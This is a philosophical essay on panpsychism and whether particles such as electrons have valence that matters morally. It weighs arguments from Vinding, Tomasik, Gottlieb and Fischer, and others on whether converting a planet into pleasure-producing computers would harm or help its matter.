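Vinding's *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* argues that there are already counterexamples to the idea that suffering is a general feature of matter. Some people with rare genetic conditions apparently never feel pain or never suffer, though their brains contain countless particles like everyone else's. Parts of their brains might be suffering without their knowledge, but Vinding replies that the experiences they do know about also involve countless particles and are not painful. The same argument applies to any moment when you feel fine.

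This is a strong objection to the view that every particle suffers noticeably and that your experience simply includes what your particles feel, because you would then never feel fine. The objection is weaker if some particles feel slightly good and others slightly bad, so that the whole is close to neutral, or if experiences blend, since a blend might lack the unpleasantness of its ingredients. It fails against the fusion view, on which the particles in a conscious brain no longer have experiences of their own, because you could then infer nothing about the particles in a rock from how you feel.

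Vinding also argues that suffering in animals depends on particular genes and complicated brain structures. If very simple processes were enough for suffering, we would expect it to accompany a much wider range of structures. Vinding compares suffering with wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it with your Instagram followers. Nobody seriously thinks electrons want this, because we know how much a mind needs in order to want it. Vinding grants that suffering is far less specific, but it may still require more machinery than we realize.

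Panpsychists might say that brains organize and intensify suffering without being its only source, as lasers do with light, but they need a reason to say this. They attribute experience to particles because they think it couldn't come from matter that has none. If valence can come from experiences that have no valence, they have no similar reason to attribute suffering to particles, and Vinding's biological evidence should count for them as much as it does for anyone else.

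### Eels and electrons

Unlike Vinding, Gottlieb and Fischer think it plausible that electrons have valence if Russellian panpsychism is true. But they don't think we can find out what is good or bad for an electron. Electrons repel each other and are attracted to protons. If eels behaved this way, we might infer that they disliked one kind of company and enjoyed the other. We would have evolutionary and physiological reasons to accept that inference about eels, but we have no such reasons in the case of electrons.

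Mørch's *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* discusses evolutionary evidence about feelings, which we have for animals but not for electrons. Pain accompanies threats to survival and reproduction, such as suffocation, hunger and burning, while pleasure accompanies eating and breathing. William James and others argued that this would be puzzling if feelings had no effects. If pain does make animals avoid its causes, eel ancestors that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive, so an eel fleeing from something harmful is probably in pain or afraid rather than delighted. Electrons don't inherit anything from ancestors, and enjoying repulsion would not make an electron less likely to survive than hating it would.

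The physiological evidence for pain in animals comes from nerves and brains. An eel's nervous system resembles those of other vertebrates, including ours. Researchers can also give an animal a painkiller and see whether it stops guarding an injury. Nobody knows how to run a comparable test on an electron, or what change in its behaviour would indicate relief from pain.

Roelofs and Kuske offer further reasons to connect valence with brains. Damaged tissue hurts only if it affects the brain, which is why an anaesthetic can stop the pain without repairing the damage. Brains also weigh drives against each other. An animal that crosses hot ground to reach food, but not to reach an empty bowl, behaves as though the crossing were unpleasant and the food were worth it.

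Tomasik could reply that a metal ball also combines everything acting on it, since it moves according to the total force. But adding forces does not show whether any of them feels good or bad.

On this account, even simple living things may lack valence, but the plant biologist František Baluška and the psychologist Arthur Reber think a single cell can subjectively evaluate what is good or bad for it. Roelofs and Kuske suggest that the symmetry argument might apply to cells too, since a simple response to a stimulus could either reduce distress or add to pleasure. They say panpsychists have written little about this. Gottlieb and Fischer think we can judge much better what would harm a plant, if plants are conscious, than what would harm an electron.

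### What conversion could do to valence

If valence arises only from special arrangements, such as those in brains, a lifeless planet probably contains none. The builders could then create pleasure there for the first time by arranging particles correctly, or suffering by arranging them incorrectly. The particles themselves would never have been better or worse off.

If each particle has a fixed valence, as it might on Lewtas's view that basic things have their experiences all the time, rebuilding the planet does not change what any surviving particle feels. The builders could end a particle's pleasure or suffering only by destroying it or, if possible, fusing it into a larger subject. If pleasure is a blend of other experiences, they might build a happy machine from particles that all feel slightly bad.

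On the fusion view, creating a machine mind ends whatever its particles felt separately. If the particles were suffering, builders would help them by fusing as many as possible, but if they were content, this would end the contentment of a vast number of subjects. Ordinary computer chips might avoid both results, because their particles may not fuse into a large mind.

Conversion could also matter if a particle's valence depends on its physical state. Tomasik guesses that processes in the sun might be more painful than processes in asteroids. If so, a civilization could reduce suffering by turning the sun's matter into heavier elements sooner. Dense stars might also contain less suffering than diffuse ones, or energy might be more painful than matter, which would be a reason to slow down nuclear fission. Tomasik offers these only as examples and admits that ranking physical processes by how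 much they suffer seems almost absurd at present.

If forces are a sign of dissatisfaction, particles in the sun may be worse off than atoms in a cold rock, because the sun's particles constantly collide, while the rock's atoms mostly vibrate around positions where the forces on them balance. But by the symmetry argument, collisions could just as well feel good and balanced forces feel bad, in which case turning a star into cold computers would make its particles worse off.

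Under the formula *w* = *c* − *kU*, fusing hydrogen into silicon would make the particles involved feel better, whatever the value of *c*, because it lowers their potential energy. Splitting silica into silicon and oxygen raises potential energy, so it would make particles feel worse, but by far less. The builders could then know that they were improving a particle's experience without knowing whether it had ever felt good. They would still need a reason to believe that particles feel better at lower potential energy, and the particles' motion cannot provide one.

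Even if builders knew which states felt best, they could not look after each particle separately, because, as Tomasik points out, anything able to supervise an atom would probably have to consist of many atoms itself. They could only change conditions on a large scale, for example by choosing whether matter stays in a hot star or becomes a cold solid. Tomasik also expects that if basic physics contains a great deal of suffering, it contains a great deal of happiness too, so a change that relieved some particles might deprive others of pleasure.

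## How much existing experience should weigh in the decision

If nobody can tell whether an electron feels good or bad, the builders of hedonium might reasonably leave electrons out of their plans. Gottlieb and Fischer reach roughly this conclusion by asking whether and how much electrons matter morally, and whether that gives anyone a reason to act differently. Tomasik is less willing to ignore electrons, because there are so many of them.

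### Whether electrons matter

A welfare subject is anything whose life can go better or worse for it, and Gottlieb and Fischer assume that every welfare subject matters morally. An electron would qualify on broad sentientism, and also on narrow sentientism if there is micro-valence. Panpsychists can resist both conclusions, but Gottlieb and Fischer think it plausible that electrons qualify on at least one of these views. Zakeri, in *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?*, agrees that micropsychism suggests particles have moral status. According to Reducing Suffering, the thesis *If matter matters* concludes that electrons do not warrant moral consideration.

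The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks panpsychism should lead us to separate experience from ethics. Roelofs and Kuske quote his remark that "a property so ubiquitous cannot in itself have any ethical significance". But a property can be ubiquitous and still matter ethically. If everyone in a hospital is in pain, each person's pain matters just as much as it would if the others were well. However, a feature that all matter has equally gives anyone deciding whether to convert matter into computation no reason to prefer one arrangement of it to another.

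### How much an electron matters

Gottlieb and Fischer use an example to show how one being can count for less than another. Suppose 5 people and 2,500 pigs are about to suffer equally for ten minutes, and we can help only one group. Relief is worth 5 units of welfare to each person and each pig. On a hierarchical view, beings differ in moral status, and the welfare of those with lower status counts for less. If a pig has a thousandth of a person's status, helping the people is worth 5 × 5 = 25, and helping the pigs is worth 2,500 × 5 × 0.001 = 12.5.

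Unitarians, such as Peter Singer, reject the discount and hold that equal amounts of welfare always count equally. But they can still favour the people if pigs have a smaller capacity for welfare. If relief is worth only 0.005 units to each pig, the total is again 12.5.

Either method could reduce an electron's importance to almost nothing, but each needs a justification. Shelly Kagan, who defends a hierarchical view, bases a being's status partly on its capacity for welfare. Gottlieb and Fischer object that this looks like double counting. If a pig has less capacity for welfare than a person, it already has less at stake, and it is odd to also give that smaller amount less weight.

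Gottlieb and Fischer also consider replaceability. If a rosemary bush dies, a new one can replace it perfectly, but a second child does not replace a child who has died. Perhaps people are irreplaceable and electrons are not, but Gottlieb and Fischer struggle to find a difference that would explain why. If a child is irreplaceable because each conscious being has its own point of view, electrons are irreplaceable too. If self-consciousness is required, infants may be replaceable, which is hard to accept. Some philosophers also think that all experience includes a minimal awareness of oneself, so electrons might have that too.

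A better explanation may be that a child has a family and a personal history. But even if electrons are replaceable, this affects only how bad it is to destroy one. We can replace a laboratory mouse with another just like it, but torturing either would still be wrong.

Capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan, which gives electrons an advantage over people. If an electron lasts 6.6 × 10²⁸ years, it needs only one part in 8 × 10²⁶ of a person's yearly welfare to match the total from an 80-year human life.

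Many people doubt that tiny amounts of welfare add up like this. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure for as long as you like. Most people would choose Haydn's life, however long the oyster lives. But an electron's capacity for welfare matters less to the builders' decision than how much they would change its welfare.

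### Whether electrons give us reasons to act

Gottlieb and Fischer think that if pleasure is good for eagles, it is good for electrons too. But since we can't tell what would please an electron, they compare electrons to sentient aliens too far away for us ever to affect. Such aliens deserve concern but play no part in our decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because converting a planet into computers might affect every electron in it.

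Gottlieb and Fischer consider the objection that we should then spend huge sums on finding out what is good for electrons, because there are so many of them. They reply that nobody has any idea how to begin, so the chance of success is extremely low. Only someone who thinks we should always maximize expected value would conclude that we must try anyway.

This is a good answer to the demand for huge sums, but it doesn't rule out a modest research effort, which could start with brains rather than electrons. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* notes that there are few well-developed theories of valence. If scientists learned that valence in brains depends on how the parts are arranged, that would be some evidence that lone electrons have none. Whatever they found, the research would be useful for understanding animals.

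Gottlieb and Fischer argue that the lack of practical consequences also makes panpsychism easier to believe. They compare it with David Lewis's theory that every possible world is as real as ours, which implies that there are talking donkeys somewhere. This is hard to believe, but it is less of a problem if it doesn't change how we should live. By contrast, Morozov (2025) concludes in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism* that the normative problem is a serious obstacle to the view. Panpsychists could say that only valence matters, retreat to panprotopsychism, separate experience from moral value, or revise their ethics to include new beings. Morozov argues that each response either has consequences that are hard to accept or weakens the reasons for being a panpsychist.

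### Tomasik's numbers

Tomasik begins with the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. If each atom has 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, together they have the sentience of 10⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁷⁰ = 10¹⁰ people, more than are now alive.

The figure of 10⁻⁷⁰ is an illustration, not an estimate of how sentient an atom is. The example shows only that atoms can be important as a group even if each one has a very small weight. If the true figure were 10⁻⁹⁰, all the atoms together would matter less than a billionth as much as one person.

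Tomasik also suggests that most suffering probably occurs at either the smallest or the largest scale, because a graph of total suffering against size would need a more complicated shape to peak in the middle. But most theories of consciousness imply that it does peak there, at around the size of brains.

The argument from vacuum fluctuations is aimed at people who give an atom far less weight than 10⁻⁷⁰. Empty space contains some energy, and physicists often describe it as full of particles that appear and vanish almost at once. Tomasik reasons that if ordinary particles matter slightly, these presumably do too, and they could keep appearing long after the last computer has stopped. He assumes a generous 10²⁰⁰ years for intelligent computation. The fluctuations would continue at least until they produced a new big bang, which by one estimate would take 10 to the power of 10 to the power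 of 10⁵⁶ years.

Dividing this number by 10²⁰⁰ subtracts 200 from an exponent that is itself 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶, which makes no noticeable difference. So unless you give the fluctuations almost exactly zero weight, they will matter more than everything intelligent beings ever do. This applies even if you think there is only a tiny chance that the fluctuations are conscious.

Tomasik reports a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that would undercut this argument. They argued that vacuum fluctuations would not happen as real events in the nearly empty universe of the far future, because nothing would be out of equilibrium to cause decoherence. Endless fluctuations would also make it surprising that our memories are real, because they would occasionally produce brains with false memories of lives like ours, and over enough time such brains would vastly outnumber people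 with real pasts. Tomasik thinks that if the fluctuations are not real, ordinary matter might still outweigh minds, but the case would be less clear.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the builders little guidance, because turning one planet into computers would not change what happens in empty space long afterwards. Tomasik replies that an advanced civilization might find ways to alter physics permanently, but that would be a different project from converting a planet.

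In practice, Tomasik does not let the largest number decide everything, and suggests dividing effort and money as follows:

- 10% for clear cases of suffering, such as that of higher animals
- 25% for insects and other creatures that are less certainly sentient but very numerous
- 40% for digital minds in the far future
- 25% for the most speculative possibilities, including suffering in basic physics

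Tomasik compares this to a parliament whose factions bargain when a policy would help one and hurt another. For example, the faction for digital minds might get to convert a few cold planets in return for leaving stars alone until people know more. This keeps any one concern from taking over, but the percentages only determine how to divide resources, not how much one electron's welfare is worth.

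### A ledger for conversion

To decide whether a conversion is worthwhile, the builders need to know what it would change:

*net value* = *N* × *d* − *L* + *M*

Here *N* is the number of existing micro-subjects, and *d* is the average change in the welfare of each. *L* is the welfare that larger subjects, such as a conscious planet, would have had if the builders had left them alone, and *M* is the welfare of the new minds. If an electron and a new mind share an experience, that experience should count only once. If an electron is annihilated or loses its experience through fusion, its welfare falls to zero.

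If conversion leaves the electrons' experience unchanged, *d* is zero and the first term disappears, however large the total is. Suppose every electron in the planet were as happy as the happiest person. The planet would contain an enormous amount of happiness, but the machine would contain just as much, so that happiness would be no reason for or against building it.

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and contains about 3.6 × 10⁵¹ protons and neutrons. Roughly half are protons, and there is one electron for each proton, so an Earth-mass planet has about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ electrons. The following examples round this to 10⁵¹.

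Suppose the finished machine contains 10²⁰ happy minds, and one unit is the welfare of one of these minds in a year. The table leaves out any larger subjects for now. All its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how much welfare an electron has, if any.

| Yearly change for each electron | Change for all 10⁵¹ electrons | New minds | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +10²⁰ | +10²⁰ |
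| −10⁻³² | −10¹⁹ | +10²⁰ | +9 × 10¹⁹ |
| −10⁻³¹ | −10²⁰ | +10²⁰ | 0 |
| −10⁻³⁰ | −10²¹ | +10²⁰ | −9 × 10²⁰ |
| +10⁻³⁰ | +10²¹ | +10²⁰ | +1.1 × 10²¹ |

The break-even loss per electron is 10²⁰ ÷ 10⁵¹ = 10⁻³¹ units. If each electron loses more than this, the harm to electrons outweighs a hundred billion billion happy minds. A hierarchical view would raise the threshold. If an electron's welfare counts for only a millionth as much as the same amount of a person's, the threshold would be 10⁻²⁵ units.

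The threshold also depends on how much matter each mind uses. With 10²⁰ minds, each uses about 60 tonnes of the planet. If a mind needed only as much matter as a human brain, about 1.4 kilograms, the planet could hold about 4 × 10²⁴ minds, and the break-even change would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ units. The planet's size doesn't affect the threshold, because the number of electrons and the number of minds it can hold both grow in proportion to its mass.

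A permanent change to an electron may continue long after the machine has stopped. Suppose the machine runs for a billion years, but each electron is worse off for 6.6 × 10²⁸ years. A yearly loss of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵¹ units per electron would then cancel out the value of the machine's 10²⁰ happy minds. Annihilation would be permanent, but a change that depends on the machine's temperature might not be, because an abandoned machine and an untouched planet might eventually become equally cold.

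The builders cannot assume that the machine will contain any minds, or that those minds will be happy. *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?* answers "surprisingly little", because panpsychism concerns how consciousness relates to matter in general. If the machine has a 10% chance of containing 10²⁰ happy minds and otherwise contains none, the expected number is 10¹⁹, and the break-even change falls to 10⁻³² units. *Mind and Value* asks whether designers could reduce this uncertainty by building systems that each meet several proposed conditions for consciousness. They could also build a variety of systems, so that some would be conscious whichever theory is correct.

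Losing a single larger subject would hardly change the totals in the table unless that subject had an enormous amount of welfare. But some people will object to adding up welfare at all. If a star is a person-like being with rights, it may be wrong to kill it even to create much more happiness.

### Ignoring what we cannot predict

If conversion is as likely to help electrons as to harm them, the expected change is zero. The builders could then ignore electrons and base their decision on things they understand better. Gottlieb and Fischer recommend something close to this, and most of us treat the unpredictable effects of our actions the same way.

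Tomasik suspects that people who reason this way are stopping early because they don't want to spend their lives helping atoms. A little more thought might reveal some reason to think the chances are not exactly equal, and with so many electrons, a tiny difference could decide the matter. Suppose conversion will either raise or lower each electron's welfare by 10⁻²⁰ units, and *p* is the probability that it lowers it. The expected loss is then:

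10⁵¹ × 10⁻²⁰ × (2*p* − 1)

This is greater than the benefit of 10²⁰ happy minds if *p* is more than about five trillionths above one half. The builders would have to estimate probabilities extremely precisely to know whether *p* is above that threshold.

But the same calculation makes it hard to act on Tomasik's suggestion. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of exactly one half from one a trillionth higher. An argument that seems to favour harm today might seem to favour benefit tomorrow, which would reverse the verdict. It may be more honest to say that we have no precise probability. *Mind and Value* calls a similar condition "cluelessness" and asks how far we should expect to remain clueless about where experience occurs.

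Ignoring electrons is also harder for people who think suffering matters more than happiness. Suppose conversion would make the electrons' experience more intense, but we don't know whether that experience is pleasant or unpleasant. If the two are equally likely and suffering counts double, each unit of added intensity has an even chance of adding one unit of value or subtracting two, for an expected loss of half a unit. For the same reason, making their experience less intense would be good in expectation.

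Tomasik is unsure whether people who give priority to preventing suffering should tell others that matter may have feelings. Most people do not share that priority, and if they came to believe the idea, they might want more matter or want to make it livelier.

### Maximizing expected value

The builders could instead estimate every probability as well as they can and choose the option with the highest expected value. They would then not dismiss an effect merely because it is strange. But this requires comparing people and electrons on a common scale, and Tomasik points out that the choice of scale can determine the answer.

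Suppose we consider two theories equally likely. Under the first, an electron matters 10⁻²⁰ times as much as a person, and under the second, 10⁻⁶⁰ times as much. If we fix a person's value at 1, an electron's average value is about 5 × 10⁻²¹, so the planet's electrons together matter as much as 5 × 10³⁰ people. If we instead fix an electron's value at 1, a person's value is either 10²⁰ or 10⁶⁰, which averages about 5 × 10⁵⁹, so the planet's electrons together matter about two billionths as much as one person.

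Both calculations use the same theories and probabilities, but they disagree because each holds a different value fixed and lets the other vary. If the theories disagreed about a plain fact, such as how intense an electron's pain is compared with a person's, we might have good reason to keep the person's value fixed. But Tomasik thinks panpsychism is a moral attitude to physical processes instead of a factual claim, and there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral views. The problem is therefore more serious for Tomasik than for panpsychists who think electrons literally have experiences.

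A second problem for everyone is that many other unlikely theories also involve enormous stakes. A builder who gives up 10²⁰ probably happy minds because of a remote chance of harming electrons could be persuaded just as easily by a remote chance that the electrons enjoy being in computers. Tomasik concludes that nobody should take such wagers at face value, because the result can change with the next discovery.

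### Delaying what cannot be undone

The builders could also wait. A planet they leave alone can be converted later, but they may be unable to restore any mind the conversion destroys. Tomasik thinks we should avoid policies whose value depends on particular assumptions about sentience and physics and leave most of these questions to our descendants.

Delaying the machine might sacrifice little of its benefit. Suppose it would produce the same amount of welfare every year for a billion years, and a 1,000-year delay would shorten its life by 1,000 years. The delay would lose a millionth of the total welfare. Waiting would be worthwhile if it gave the builders more than a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding a mistake whose harm would equal the machine's total benefit.

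Without some limit, though, this argument could justify another delay every 1,000 years. Delay is useful only while the builders have a reasonable chance of learning something. They might learn whether machines can be happy, or whether stars have minds of their own. But if the symmetry argument about electrons is right, they may never learn from an electron's movements whether it feels good or bad.

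Waiting could also cause harm. If the planet's electrons are suffering and conversion would help them, each year of delay prolongs their suffering. The case for delay is strongest when the builders might destroy a large, organized subject, and weakest for a small, cold asteroid.

### Skrbina and Mathews on the value of matter

Some philosophers think matter deserves respect even if we can't measure its welfare. In *Ethics, Eco-Philosophy, and Universal Sympathy*, Skrbina holds that if everything has a mind, everything has intrinsic value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Skrbina also thinks the belief that all things have minds is the best basis for sympathy with them. Kuske and Roelofs, in a companion to their paper on ethics, ask whether it makes sense to call such sympathy justified. If panpsychism is true, a person who feels akin to a rock is right that they have something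 in common, but the person still doesn't know what would be good for the rock.

The most common objection is that if everything matters, we can't do anything. Roelofs and Kuske report that environmental philosophers usually reject an "everything ethic" as absurd and unworkable. Goff raises a version of the problem for vegans who avoid eating sentient creatures, because if plants are sentient too, they would have little left to eat.

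It is also hard to say what would count as harming a lifeless thing. Roelofs and Kuske discuss Simon James's example of a china vase. We call a chip in the vase damage because we have an idea of how a vase should be. From a more detached point of view, the vase has only changed from one state to another. Turning a planet into a computer changes it far more, but we would still need to explain why the change is bad for the planet.

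The objection is less serious if things can matter to different degrees. *Weak Panpsychism and Environmental Ethics* (Andrews, 1998) argues that even if mind-like qualities are widespread in nature, some beings may have higher moral standing than others. A person could then count for more than a carrot, and a carrot for more than a stone. But these differences don't settle whether to convert the planet. If matter is valuable simply because it has a mind-like nature, a machine made from the planet's matter has as much of this value as the planet did. Skrbina's view counts against conversion only if the way the planet is arranged also has value.

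The publicity for Mathews's *Reinhabiting Reality* describes an attitude of "letting things be", in contrast to the modern urge to make things better. This approach does not depend on adding up value. Rigby explains in *Minding (about) Matter* that Mathews wants us to cherish what already exists and let the world "grow old" instead of remaking it to fit our latest ideal. Mathews complains that modern society "blasts and quarries the ground, imposing its own alien designs upon it". Taking a planet apart to turn it into pleasure would be an extreme example of imposing such designs.

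Mathews (2021), in *Law in the Living Cosmos*, gives a more general rule that we should pursue our own ends in ways that support the ends of others. For example, small Australian marsupials dig for truffles and tubers, which lets air and water into the soil and helps the woodland that feeds them. Mathews thinks that accommodating others in this way also helps the cosmic self maintain and increase its existence. The pattern is a law that people can break, but doing so damages the system they depend on.

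A rule like this can guide action even if everything matters, because following it does not require anyone to compare the welfare of electrons and people. Its implications are clear for someone who wants to cut down a forest, but less clear for a barren planet, which has no organisms whose ends the builders could support. The builders might argue that conversion would help the cosmos increase its own existence, though a machine that only feels pleasure and maintains nothing would be a poor example of what Mathews has in mind.

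The argument for the rule is also questionable. Mathews points out that cooperation saves energy and so helps species survive, but it does not follow that everyone ought to cooperate. Predators survive too, and Mathews accepts that a predator and its individual prey hardly support each other.

A larger problem is that letting things be could mean leaving them in pain. According to Rigby, Mathews thinks the cosmos shares the suffering of the creatures within it and accepts this as unavoidable in a rich and varied world. People who want to build hedonium are unlikely to agree that such a world is worth the suffering. Rigby explains that Mathews's advice also applies to things people have made, including ugly cities, which we should care for and repair instead of tearing down to start again. The same attitude would therefore favour leaving a planet alone if somebody had already turned it into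 hedonium.
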